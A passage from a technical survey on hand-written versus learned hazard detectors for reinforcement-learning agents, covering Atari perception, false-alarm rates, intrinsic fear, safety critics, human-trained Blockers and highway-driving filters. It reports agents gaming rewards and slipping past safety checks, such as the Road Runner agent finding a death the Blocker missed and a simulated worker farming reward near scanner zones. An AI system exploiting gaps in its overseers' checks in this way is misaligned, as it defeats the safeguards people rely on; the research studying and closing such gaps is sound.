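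|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale pixels | 96.3 | −2.4 | 21 | −4.4 |
| Objects as drawn, no background | 97.1 | 76.8 | 21 | 20.0 |
| White boxes where the objects are | 98.6 | 96.2 | 21 | 11.3 |
| A separate layer of boxes for each type of object | 99.1 | 98.5 | 21 | 12.4 |
| A list of positions and other properties | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21 | −21.0 |

Recolouring the boxers ruined the pixel agent's performance but had no effect on the agent given a list of objects. This is good evidence for giving the policy objects, but the benefit depends on an extractor that can still find the boxers after they change colour, and the experiment doesn't test whether a colour-based one could.

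The Pong results suggest that an agent given clean inputs can still learn a misleading shortcut. The opponent normally follows the ball, so an agent can win by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agent with the list evidently relied on this shortcut more than the other agents did, and it lost every point when the opponent stood still. The two agents with boxes did better on average, but their results varied widely. An agent given a hazard verdict as input may likewise learn to use it as a sign of something that only happens to coincide with danger in training.

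*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) extended these tests to many more agents and compared them with over 120 human players on 15 games. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a modified version. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, so most of the modifications made the games easier. The most robust of the pixel-based agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Agents that received objects as input coped well with colour changes but did badly on most of the games in which objects behaved differently, so a perception step that ignores colour solves only part of the problem.

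The weakness persists. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the games so that researchers can edit the rules and graphics directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games performed worse under most modifications, and on several games, changing only the graphics was enough to make a pixel-based agent fail.

Designers have several ways to make a perception step less dependent on colour, each with its own cost:

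- **Read the game's memory.** OCAtari's second method does this. It runs about 50 times faster than the colour search on average and keeps track of objects that blink or overlap. A robot's surroundings have no such memory to read.
- **Look for motion.** Repainting a car doesn't change how it moves. But a motion detector may miss anything that stands still, and a parked car can be as hard an obstacle as a moving one.
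- **Ignore colour.** In Ms. Pacman, colour distinguishes dangerous ghosts from those the player can eat, so a detector that ignores it can't tell which ghosts to avoid.
- **Vary the colours in training.** JAXtari makes this cheap for a trained perception step. A hand-written one doesn't learn from the variation, although its authors can use the same modified games to test it.

### When almost every alarm is false

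The rarer the hazard, the larger the share of false alarms. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 99% of the dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 steps, it raises on average

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 real alarms and
- 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false alarms.

About 100 alarms in 101 are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one safe step in 10,000, rather than one in 100.

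The effect on learning depends on how the designers connect the detector. If its verdict is an input to the agent, an alarm means that the probability of danger has risen from 0.01% to about 1%. Suppose the agent loses 100 points in a collision and 2 points by avoiding the flagged spot. If it ignores the alarm, it loses 0.0098 × 100 = 0.98 points on average, so the best policy is to ignore the detector, even though it catches 99% of hazards. Heeding the alarm is better only when the collision penalty exceeds about 204 points. The agent can learn to do better if something else in the observation separates false alarms from real ones.

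When used as a penalty, the same detector adds noise. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that ignores danger receives on average about 10 false penalties and 0.1 real ones. If the false alarms occur at random, they affect all policies equally at each step, so they don't change the policies' ranking in episodes of fixed length. But the number of false alarms varies by about 3 from one episode to the next, which hides the 0.1 real penalties that the agent could prevent by avoiding the hazard. An algorithm that compared policies by their total penalties would need about 1,000 episodes to reduce the random error in the average to 0.1. False penalties also add to the incentive to end an episode early.

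False alarms can make a cost limit impossible to meet. If the designers allow one alarm per episode and the detector raises ten false ones whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies the limit. Training then keeps raising the weight on the cost until the task reward hardly counts.

With an action filter, false alarms do more harm when they recur in the same places than when they occur at random. A random false alarm that clears after one step delays the agent only briefly. But if the detector always flags the same 1% of safe cells, a route through 100 safe cells has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of avoiding them all, and the filter permanently blocks the other 63% of such routes.

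Hand-written rules often produce repeated false alarms, because a rule makes the same mistake every time it sees the same thing. In Space Invaders, for example, Delfosse and colleagues mention that image-based detectors can pick up enemies that have already exploded. Their memory-based method leaves these enemies out.

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the detector still catches 98% of hazards (0.99²), false alarms drop to one in 10,000 safe steps (0.01²), and about half of all alarms are real. But two pictures of the same red carpet don't give independent errors. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response, so a car moving at 10 m/s and making two decisions per second travels another 5 metres before it starts to brake.

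### Training that finds the gaps

Designers usually state a detector's miss rate for an ordinary sample of hazards, but training pushes an agent toward any missed hazard that raises its reward. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 dangerous shortcuts, each of which would save the robot time, and the detector misses 10 of them and blocks the other 990. A robot rewarded for speed learns that those 10 are faster than the safe routes and takes them whenever it can. The detector still misses only 1% of the dangerous shortcuts in the warehouse, but it misses all of the ones that the robot uses.

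This happens only if the harm doesn't reduce the robot's reward. A robot that loses points for each collision can learn to avoid the 10 shortcuts by itself, if it collides often enough in training. The risk is greatest when accidents are rare or when only the detector measures the harm.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) used a learner to look for such gaps. The study simulated a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor. Ceiling cameras track the robot and a worker, and a controller predicts where the worker will go and uses the prediction to steer the robot. As a backup, laser scanners monitor fixed zones around the robot and stop it if anything enters them. This backup is a hand-built detector with an override. The learner was the simulated worker, who chose a walking speed and a turning rate at each step and was rewarded for getting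 into danger.

In one case, the worker learned to approach through a gap between the scanner zones and was hit by the robot. The rule "stop if something is in the zone" worked as written, but the zones didn't cover every approach.

The learner also found a gap in its own reward. At each step, the worker received

- between 100 and 200 for a collision, depending on how fast both were moving,
- e^(−d) if the robot was moving and d metres away, and
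- 0 otherwise.

The worker often entered the scanner zone, stayed until the robot stopped, left so that it started again, and repeated this until time ran out, instead of causing a collision. Just outside a 1.25-metre zone, each step gives a reward of e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.29. Ignoring discounting, about 350 such steps give as much reward as the mildest collision.

Huck and colleagues first tried ending a run if the worker stayed in the zone for too long without a collision, which reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. They then gave the worker a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the highest risk reached during it. Stepping in and out no longer increased the reward, and they found no further cases. The change also saved computing time, cutting the average test run from 78 hours to 35 in one setting where the robot approached from behind.

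Designers can use Huck and colleagues' method as a remedy, by letting a learner attack the detector in simulation before anyone relies on it. The worker trained with the new reward found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, but it did little better at finding different kinds of collision. Across six settings with a scanner-equipped robot, each with nine kinds to find, the worker found 38 of the 54 with the new reward, 37 with the old one and 35 by walking randomly. No method found all nine kinds in any setting, so one search that finds no collisions is weak evidence that the detector has no gaps left. The study also covers only one simulated robot.

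In Pommerman, learning agents exploited SimpleAgent's vulnerability to diagonal blocking and won without laying any bombs. Gao and colleagues therefore changed SimpleAgent so that it lays a bomb only when it is certain to kill. Skynet won about 70% of its games against the original but only about 10% against the changed version, though many of the other games were draws. A win rate can therefore be misleading when the learner has found a flaw in its opponent's rules.

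### Keeping the rules correct

Each new rule has to work with all the old ones. Four rules form 6 pairs, and twenty form 190. Even two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose Skynet's filter also had a rule against standing on the border when the walls collapse. For an agent on the border, the flame rule might forbid the only cell further in, while the new rule forbids staying on the border. The agent would have no allowed action, and someone would have to decide which rule takes priority.

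The OCAtari project shows how much work the perception step alone can take. Its colour search covered 46 games and its memory method 44, and each game needed its own definitions. To find where a game stores its objects, Delfosse and colleagues had people or programs play it and compared the objects on screen with each of the 128 bytes of memory. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched what happened on screen. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and changing one of them has no lasting effect because the game overwrites it. Kangaroo spreads the player's position over several values, one of which is a code for the height.

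The lists omit the mazes in Ms. Pacman because the mazes aren't in the memory, and the project had not found a good way to describe them. A hazard rule that uses the lists can measure the straight-line distance to a ghost but not the distance along the corridors, so it would raise an alarm for a ghost on the other side of a wall.

JAXtari rewrites more than 45 games by hand, which the paper describes as much more work than running the originals in an emulator. For each game, one language model extracted the rules from the manuals, and another searched the code for missing or extra rules. People then compared the code with the rules and played the rewrite and the original side by side. Small differences may remain in timing and collisions, and a hazard rule can depend on these details.

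These projects are evidence that writing accurate rules for many different worlds takes a lot of work. They are weaker evidence for the common claim that large sets of rules break down, because they include no count of how often changing one rule broke another. Games are also an unusually easy case, since an Atari game from the 1980s stays the same unless a researcher modifies it.

Designers can limit the work by writing fewer, more general rules. Gao and colleagues' escape check, for example, covers every bomb on the board, however many there are. Designers can also repeat their checks after each change, by rerunning the proof behind a rule or by training and testing an agent again. Retraining has become much faster. On one graphics processor, a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps of a JAXtari game in under an hour from pixels, and in under 17 minutes from a list of objects.

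## What does it take to learn a hazard detector?

A hand-built detector misses any hazard its designers left out. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue that hand-coding doesn't scale to complex domains where accidents take many forms. The alternative is to learn the detector from examples, which can come from the agent's own accidents, a person watching the agent, a small set of prepared images or earlier tasks. People still have to decide what counts as an accident, and collecting examples can cause harm, take labour or require data, depending on the source.

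### Why agents forget disasters

An agent that loses reward in every accident may still need a separate detector, because it doesn't reliably remember what it learns from the loss. Deep Q-learning trains its network on a store of past moves. As the agent gets better at avoiding a hazard, fewer of those moves involve it, until almost nothing in the training data keeps the network's estimate of the hazard's value low. The estimate drifts upwards, and the agent returns to the hazard and has to learn to avoid it again.

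*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) points out that a bigger penalty doesn't stop the agent from forgetting, because the agent discards the penalty from its store along with the move that incurred it. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state doesn't forget, but such tables are impractical in large worlds.

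A very simple game, Adventure Seeker, shows the effect. The player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of s at each step. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. Going past either end is fatal. A good policy climbs to some point near the top and steps back whenever it passes that point. A deep Q-network soon finds such a policy, but with further training it switches to always moving right, because the reward rises all the way to the right edge.

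Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in the game Pong, where they declared it a catastrophe for the agent's paddle to come close to the bottom of the screen. They counted how often a trained agent tried to go there, with a filter in place to stop it:

| How the agent picks its action | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
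| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not stop the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, so chance alone does not explain them. They stopped only when learning also stopped. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

### Learning from catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network with a memory of its own. This fear model F estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. Training works as follows:

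1. When a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states just before it, up to the fear radius, into a danger store. It puts the earlier states of that episode into a safe store.
2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger store, with the label 1, and half from the safe store, with the label 0.
3. The program subtracts the model's output from the Q-learning target, which becomes

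y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The fear factor λ scales the penalty, so with λ = 0.5 and F = 0.8, the target drops by 0.4. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger store to keep all of them, so the fear model keeps training on old ones long after the agent has stopped having them. The designers only have to supply a signal when a catastrophe happens.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger store inflates the fear model's probability estimates. If one state in 1,000 comes shortly before a catastrophe, a well-trained fear model will still give 0.5 to a state of average danger, because half of its training examples are dangerous. Its output ranks states by danger, but designers shouldn't read it as the true probability when they choose λ.

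Like any hazard penalty, fear can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states with probability at most ε, then the policy that is best under an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, but 0.4 for λ = 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker. A loss of 0.4 is large when the maximum reward is 1. They also prove that errors in the fear model matter less as examples accumulate, but this bound includes a constant of 3,200, so it is informative only for very large samples.

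The first limit is useful only where the best policy stays well away from danger. Lipton and colleagues' own example, a robot barber, doesn't fit this condition well, because the robot gets more reward for a closer shave and the best shave is only just short of a cut.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Balancing a pole on a cart needed a longer radius, which Lipton and colleagues set to 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model output a warning for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Its output in successful runs was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably helped the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model did no better than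 ordinary Q-learning.

The results were less uniform on Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, the ordinary agent earned nothing over a few thousand episodes, while the one with intrinsic fear learned quickly. In Seaquest, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same, possibly because the agent had learned to trade lives for points.

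### Safety critics

A fear radius is a fixed cut-off, and designers have to guess it. A safety critic instead learns to estimate the chance of any future violation, much as Q-learning estimates future reward. Let c(s′) be 1 if the agent's action leads to a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate for that action trains towards

c(s′) + (1 − c(s′)) · γ · Q_safe(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action. At γ = 0.9, an action that causes a violation at once has the value 1. If the violation is certain but comes two steps later, the value is 0.9² = 0.81, so the warning fades gradually with distance.

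*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* describes a version by Srinivasan and colleagues (2020). They first train the critic on a random policy's experience. The agent then learns its task while the critic blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

A critic's estimate depends on the policy that produced its data. In the red-cell grid, an agent moving at random beside the lava has a one-in-four chance of entering it at the next step, whereas a careful agent has none. A critic trained on random behaviour can therefore reject moves that a careful agent could make safely. Pranger and Könighofer's risk calculation avoids these false alarms by assuming the safest behaviour after the first action, but it requires a model of the environment, while a critic requires only experience that includes enough violations to learn from.

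### Learning from a person who steps in

Saunders and colleagues wanted to avoid even the first catastrophe, so they put a person between the agent and the game. Their procedure had three stages:

1. Two of the researchers took the role of overseer and watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
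2. An image network, the Blocker, trained on the recorded states and actions to predict which ones the overseer had blocked.
3. The Blocker took over, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers favoured a low threshold for blocking because a miss was worse than a false alarm. They suggest starting with a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms, then raising it until the agent can learn the game.

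The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong, and the agent still mastered the game. It also prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker worked equally well with other learning algorithms, and even with an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

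Road Runner was harder because a catastrophe, defined here as losing a life on the first level, can happen in more varied ways. The final Blocker cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. In this game, an agent can score higher by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by moving on to the second. An earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without any oversight. The Blocker presumably missed the danger because that corner looks different from the rest of the screen.

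The researchers could fix the problem only after they noticed the deaths. They then spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

#### The price of labels

The time a person has to watch is

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the network needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

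The untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone, so examples came quickly. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching, even for a hazard as simple as the bottom of a screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Labeling therefore takes the most human time when hazards are rare or the agent already behaves well. Saunders and colleagues propose letting the agent look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory, provided that the program never fails to call when a new hazard is near.

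They also chose hazards that can be averted by one action at the last moment. Other disasters begin much earlier. An agent that loses a point in Pong may have made its decisive mistake hundreds of frames before, in which case an overseer who waits until the loss is imminent can't prevent it.

### Learning from a few dozen examples

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent to detect danger from very few labels. They tested it in Sidewalk, a 3D simulation where the agent walks along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, so an agent that has never reached the goal gets zero reward whether it steps into the street or wanders until time runs out at 150 steps.

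The hazard detector used 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety. Each example was a short sequence of images from three actions, which led towards the street in the dangerous examples and in some other direction in the safe ones. A memory network stored the examples and, during training, compared them with the agent's last three images. The agent received a penalty if the match with the dangerous examples exceeded a threshold.

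An earlier method from the same group judged single images. Sanchez and colleagues object that such a detector penalises the mere presence of a hazard. A self-driving car, for example, has to share the road with other vehicles, and a sequence of images can show whether the car is heading towards one. For comparison, they trained the single-image method on the last image from each of the same examples. All agents learned with PPO, and the table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

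| Penalty from | Threshold | Steps per episode | Penalty per episode | Task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear model | – | 115.1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Single images | – | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequences | 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequences | 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Sequences | 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Compared with PPO alone, agents lasted 14 to 20 steps longer with the two lower thresholds and slightly less time with the highest. The difference between 0.25 and 0.60 is too small to mean much, since the results varied by about ten steps.

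None of these agents learned the task. The average reward was close to zero at every threshold, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known optimal policy. The agents with a fear model almost never reached the goal, so most episodes that ended before 150 steps must have ended in the street. The examples meant the agent didn't have to discover the danger itself, but it still ran into danger during training. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to reach the goal to PPO's weak exploration. They warn against using the method in critical infrastructure because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risks.

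The single-image method made things worse. It always gave some penalty, averaging about 0.49 per step. At that rate, a full episode of 150 steps reduces the total reward by about 73, while walking into the street after ten steps ends the episode and reduces the total by about 5. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly, even if that meant walking into the street, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

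### Learning from other tasks

If several tasks share a hazard, an agent can learn about it in one and use that knowledge in the next, as with the "priors" of Karimpanal and colleagues. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, use a separate network that stays fixed while the agent learns a new task. This instinct network proposes an action of its own and decides how much control to take:

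a = m · a_policy + (1 − m) · a_instinct.

The policy has full control when m = 1, and the instinct does when m = 0. In the 2020 version, m can differ between directions of movement.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the weights of the instinct and the policy's starting weights. In each generation, it tested 480 candidates on learning to reach four goals among four forbidden zones, then copied the best tenth with small random changes. Each candidate took 2,000 steps per goal, or 3.84 million steps per generation across all candidates. The agents could enter the forbidden zones throughout, at a penalty of 10 per step, so this training should be done in a simulator.

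Grbic and Risi then measured how safely the resulting agents could learn to reach a goal. In the last column, values closer to zero mean the agent stayed closer to its goal.

| Policy | Instinct | Average violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | evolved | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved without an instinct | none | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Untrained | none | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved | switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
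| Untrained | evolved | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The first two rows are equally safe, so the instinct mainly let a safe agent reach its goals. The last row tests whether the instinct works as a detector for other agents, and there it removed only a little over half of the violations. It had evolved together with one policy and depended on how that policy behaved near hazards.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, the 2021 sequel, addressed this by giving the instinct the policy's proposed action as an extra input. It also replaced evolution with two rounds of ordinary training. First, a policy learned to reach a goal in a world without hazards. The researchers then froze this policy, added hazards, and trained the instinct to keep it out of them, with the reward

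(1 − 100h) · m · r · 15,

where h is 1 during a collision and r is the reward for getting closer to the goal. The instinct earns most when the policy has full control and nothing goes wrong, so it has a reason to act only near hazards. As printed, the formula has a flaw. If the agent collides while moving away from its goal, both r and the first factor are negative, so the instinct is rewarded for the collision. The frozen policy usually heads for its goal, which may be why this did no obvious harm.

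The finished instinct then protected untrained policies in two new tasks, pressing buttons and pushing a box. In the button task, protected agents had a median of 608 collisions per training run. Each run had about 64,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, so they collided roughly once every hundred episodes. Agents without the instinct collided far more often, even if they had already practised avoiding hazards on the first task. The protected agents moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward.

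Both projects simplified perception. The simulated agents had range sensors that responded only to hazards, so the instinct didn't have to learn to recognize them. It learned just the hazard rule, and it would transfer only to tasks where the same sensors detect the same hazards.

### Does the knowledge hold in new places?

A learned response to danger may work only in the places where the agent learned it. The lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the bridge moves by one cell after training, is an extreme case because the agent trains on a single map. Two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, trained on the original map for a million steps. On the changed map, they averaged returns of −78.5 and −72.5, in a game that gives +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. Some ran straight into the lava, and others pushed against the same wall until the episode ended after 100 steps.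 The agents hadn't learned a general response to lava. Neither had a separate hazard detector, so the test doesn't show whether a network trained specifically to recognise lava would have done better.

Kenton and colleagues tested a learned detector, a network that blocks moves it predicts to be catastrophic. In the harder version of their grids, the agent sees only the cells around it and uncovers the map as it moves. They compared the detector with an ensemble of nine Q-networks trained separately from different starting weights. The ensemble agent takes the action with the highest average estimate across the networks.

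Averaging helps when only a few networks are wrong. Suppose eight networks value a move into the lava at −0.8 and one mistakenly values it at +0.9. The average is about −0.6, so the agent prefers any move with a higher average. An agent using only the mistaken network might have moved into the lava. On new grids, both the blocker and the ensemble reduced catastrophes, even when the agent had trained on only a few grids, but neither eliminated them.

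Kenton and colleagues next tested CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must jump over lava to reach a coin. They trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels and combined the agents' choices by voting or averaging. Combining them made no significant difference to catastrophes on new levels. They didn't try a blocker in CoinRun.

One reason is the delay between the mistake and the harm. In the grids, the agent enters the lava one step after the wrong decision. In CoinRun, it may land in the lava about five steps after it jumps, and it can't change course in mid-air. The Oxford research group OATML, in its account of the study, suspects that combining agents adds a further problem because their choices may not fit together over time. One agent might plan to jump early and another to take a longer run-up. Either plan could work, but voting at every step can mix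 the two and land the agent in the lava.

The ensemble was more useful for deciding when to ask for help. Kenton and colleagues calculated a warning score

U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future reward, σ is how much the estimates disagree, and α and β are weights. Taking disagreement into account made it easier to predict a catastrophe on the next step for agents trained on ten levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step before landing would come too late in CoinRun, since the agent is already in the air.

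### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter can, in principle, deal with such delays when the only input is a camera image. A network compresses the image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, whose entries need not have any meaning for people. A typical filter of this kind has three learned parts:

- **A world model** predicts the next latent state z′ for each action.
- **A failure classifier** ℓ(z) gives a positive number if the state is safe and a negative one if it is a failure.
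- **A value function** V(z) looks further ahead. It trains towards

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max V(z′) ),

where the maximum runs over the available actions. V is the lowest safety margin that the agent will meet from now on, even if it acts as safely as it can. The filter rejects an action if V(z′) is negative.

In CoinRun, an agent in mid-air above the lava hasn't failed yet, so ℓ might be +1. But every action ends in the lava, where ℓ might be −1, so V is −1 throughout the fall. Before take-off, the filter can reject the jump because it leads to a state with a negative value, while the agent can still choose another action. The failure classifier alone would give no warning until the agent landed.

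The value function can train on sequences predicted by the world model, so it can learn from many failures without the agent actually failing. The other two parts still need data. The world model needs recordings that come close to failure, or its predictions there will be unreliable, and people have to label which images show a failure. Designers can start from a general-purpose vision network instead of training the image network from scratch, as *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* does.

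A policy that trains with a learned filter in place, as in *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence*, can also learn to exploit hazards that the filter misses. The Road Runner agent did this with its Blocker.

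## Which does better when the two are compared?

A clean test would train the same agent twice, once with a hand-written hazard detector and once with a learned one, and keep everything else the same. Published comparisons differ from this design. In studies of highway driving, the learned part depends on the hand-written rule. In Go and in 3D games, researchers compared agents with and without built-in knowledge, and in the dungeon game NetHack they compared complete game-playing programs.

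The results still bear on a prediction by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that search and learning eventually do better because they keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

### A minimum gap and a learned look-ahead

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a car on a simulated three-lane highway with up to six other cars around it. The agent receives 20 numbers, mostly distances and relative speeds, and chooses among eight actions such as braking or changing lanes. The hand-written rule accepts an action only if

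d − T_min · v > d_min,

where d is the gap to another car, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, T_min is a minimum time to collision and d_min is the smallest permitted gap. If the rule rejects an action, the program brakes hard, brakes gently or holds its speed, depending on how many seconds remain before a collision.

Suppose T_min is 2 seconds and d_min is 5 metres. A car 25 metres ahead that is getting closer at 8 m/s will be 25 − 16 = 9 metres away after 2 seconds, so the rule accepts the action. At 11 m/s, the car will be only 3 metres away, so the rule rejects the action.

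The learned part is a neural network that predicts the next several states from past states and actions. Baheri and colleagues trained it on the recorded driving of an earlier agent. While the new agent trains, the program subtracts a large penalty from the reward if any predicted state breaks the minimum-gap rule. As with intrinsic fear, the dangerous moves go into a separate store that supplies half of every training batch.

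Baheri and colleagues trained three agents for 3,500 episodes each: one with no safety module, one with the rule alone, and one with the rule and the look-ahead. The agent with both earned more reward than the one with the rule alone. It also had significantly fewer collisions in 3,000 test runs, although the counts appear only in a chart.

The result supports looking ahead, but it does not show that learning beats rules. The network predicts where the cars will be, while the hand-written rule still decides whether that is dangerous, and no agent used a learned test for danger alone. A hand-written forecast that assumes every car keeps its current speed might have brought some of the same benefit, but nobody tested one.

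The rule was also a weak baseline, because it uses only the cars' relative speed. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, v is zero and any gap above 5 metres passes the rule. If the car in front then brakes hard and the agent reacts half a second later, the agent covers 15 metres before its brakes take effect, so even with equally good brakes it needs at least that gap to avoid a crash.

A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020), had the network predict three possible futures instead of one, since a nearby driver might stay in lane or pull out. The agent receives the penalty if any of the three breaks the rule. The paper's charts again show this agent earning more reward than the agent with a single prediction and having fewer collisions in traffic of 6 to 24 vehicles.

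Either better prediction or extra caution may explain this. If each of the three predicted futures has an independent 10% chance of showing a collision that won't happen, the chance that at least one shows such a collision is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A fair control would use a single prediction with a minimum gap large enough to raise the same number of alarms.

### Safe-distance rules with learned experts

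A stronger rule takes both cars' braking into account. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, define the safe distance as the gap that still prevents a collision if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. In the usual case, it is

v·δ + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

where v and b are the speed and maximum braking of the car behind, v_f and b_f are those of the car in front, and δ is the reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.125 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, a car driving at 10 m/s behind one at 5 m/s needs 1.25 + 8.33 − 2.08 = 7.5 metres.

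The program checks this distance for the four nearest cars, in front and behind in two lanes. A hand-written table with 16 rows, one for each combination of results, lists which of four actions are allowed: speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lane. The reward is also zero whenever a required distance is not met.

Yan and colleagues use up to 11 networks, which they call experts. The first chooses among all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, the program switches to an expert trained without that action, and if that expert's choice is also forbidden, to one trained without either action. The second and third choices therefore always come from networks trained for that situation, whereas an ordinary filter takes the first network's next-ranked action.

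The table below gives the share of test episodes without a collision in the driving simulator CARLA. In the last three rows, cars in the next lane sometimes force their way in front of the agent.

| Scenario | Deep Q-learning alone | With a learned cost limit | With a safe-distance filter | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
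| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced cut-ins | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced cut-ins | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced cut-ins | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

The two middle columns come closest to a direct comparison. One agent learns about danger from a cost signal, and the other has a hand-written rule that checks its actions in order of estimated value. In ordinary traffic, the agent with the rule always does better. With forced cut-ins, its advantage disappears in two of the three scenarios. The rule assumes that danger comes from a car braking ahead, which doesn't hold when a car swerves into a gap of a few metres.

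The full framework handles cut-ins much better, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from learning. Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time in the two-lane scenario with cut-ins. Collision-free episodes fell from 92.9% to 38.8% without the extra experts, and to 37.7% without a set of hand-written functions that, among other things, determine whether to finish or abandon a lane change already under way. Both the learned and the hand-written additions seem necessary. No test removed only the safe-distance rule.

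Handing control to a complete rule-based driver worked less well than filtering. When a standard car-following model took over after an agent's unsafe choices, the agent avoided collisions in 89.1% of ordinary two-lane episodes but only 48.2% of merging ones. Taking over is harder than filtering because it requires knowing how to drive out of danger, not just recognizing that an action is dangerous.

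These are mild conditions for a highway. The agent never exceeds 10 m/s (36 km/h), and it gets the exact position of every car from the simulator. It still crashed in 13.4% of episodes on a three-lane road with forced cut-ins, although Yan and colleagues conclude that their method avoids collisions in both training and use. In the two-lane version, it had no collisions during training but crashed in about 7% of test episodes, and the researchers don't explain why.

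Developers of commercial systems have also kept rules alongside learned components. In 2017, three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for distances and right of way that Baheri and colleagues cite as the leading example of the rule-based approach. Nvidia describes its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two parallel stacks, with a learned end-to-end model that drives and a classical safety stack as a guardrail. Engineers choose such a design based on what they judge they can verify, so its use doesn't show how many crashes each part would prevent alone.

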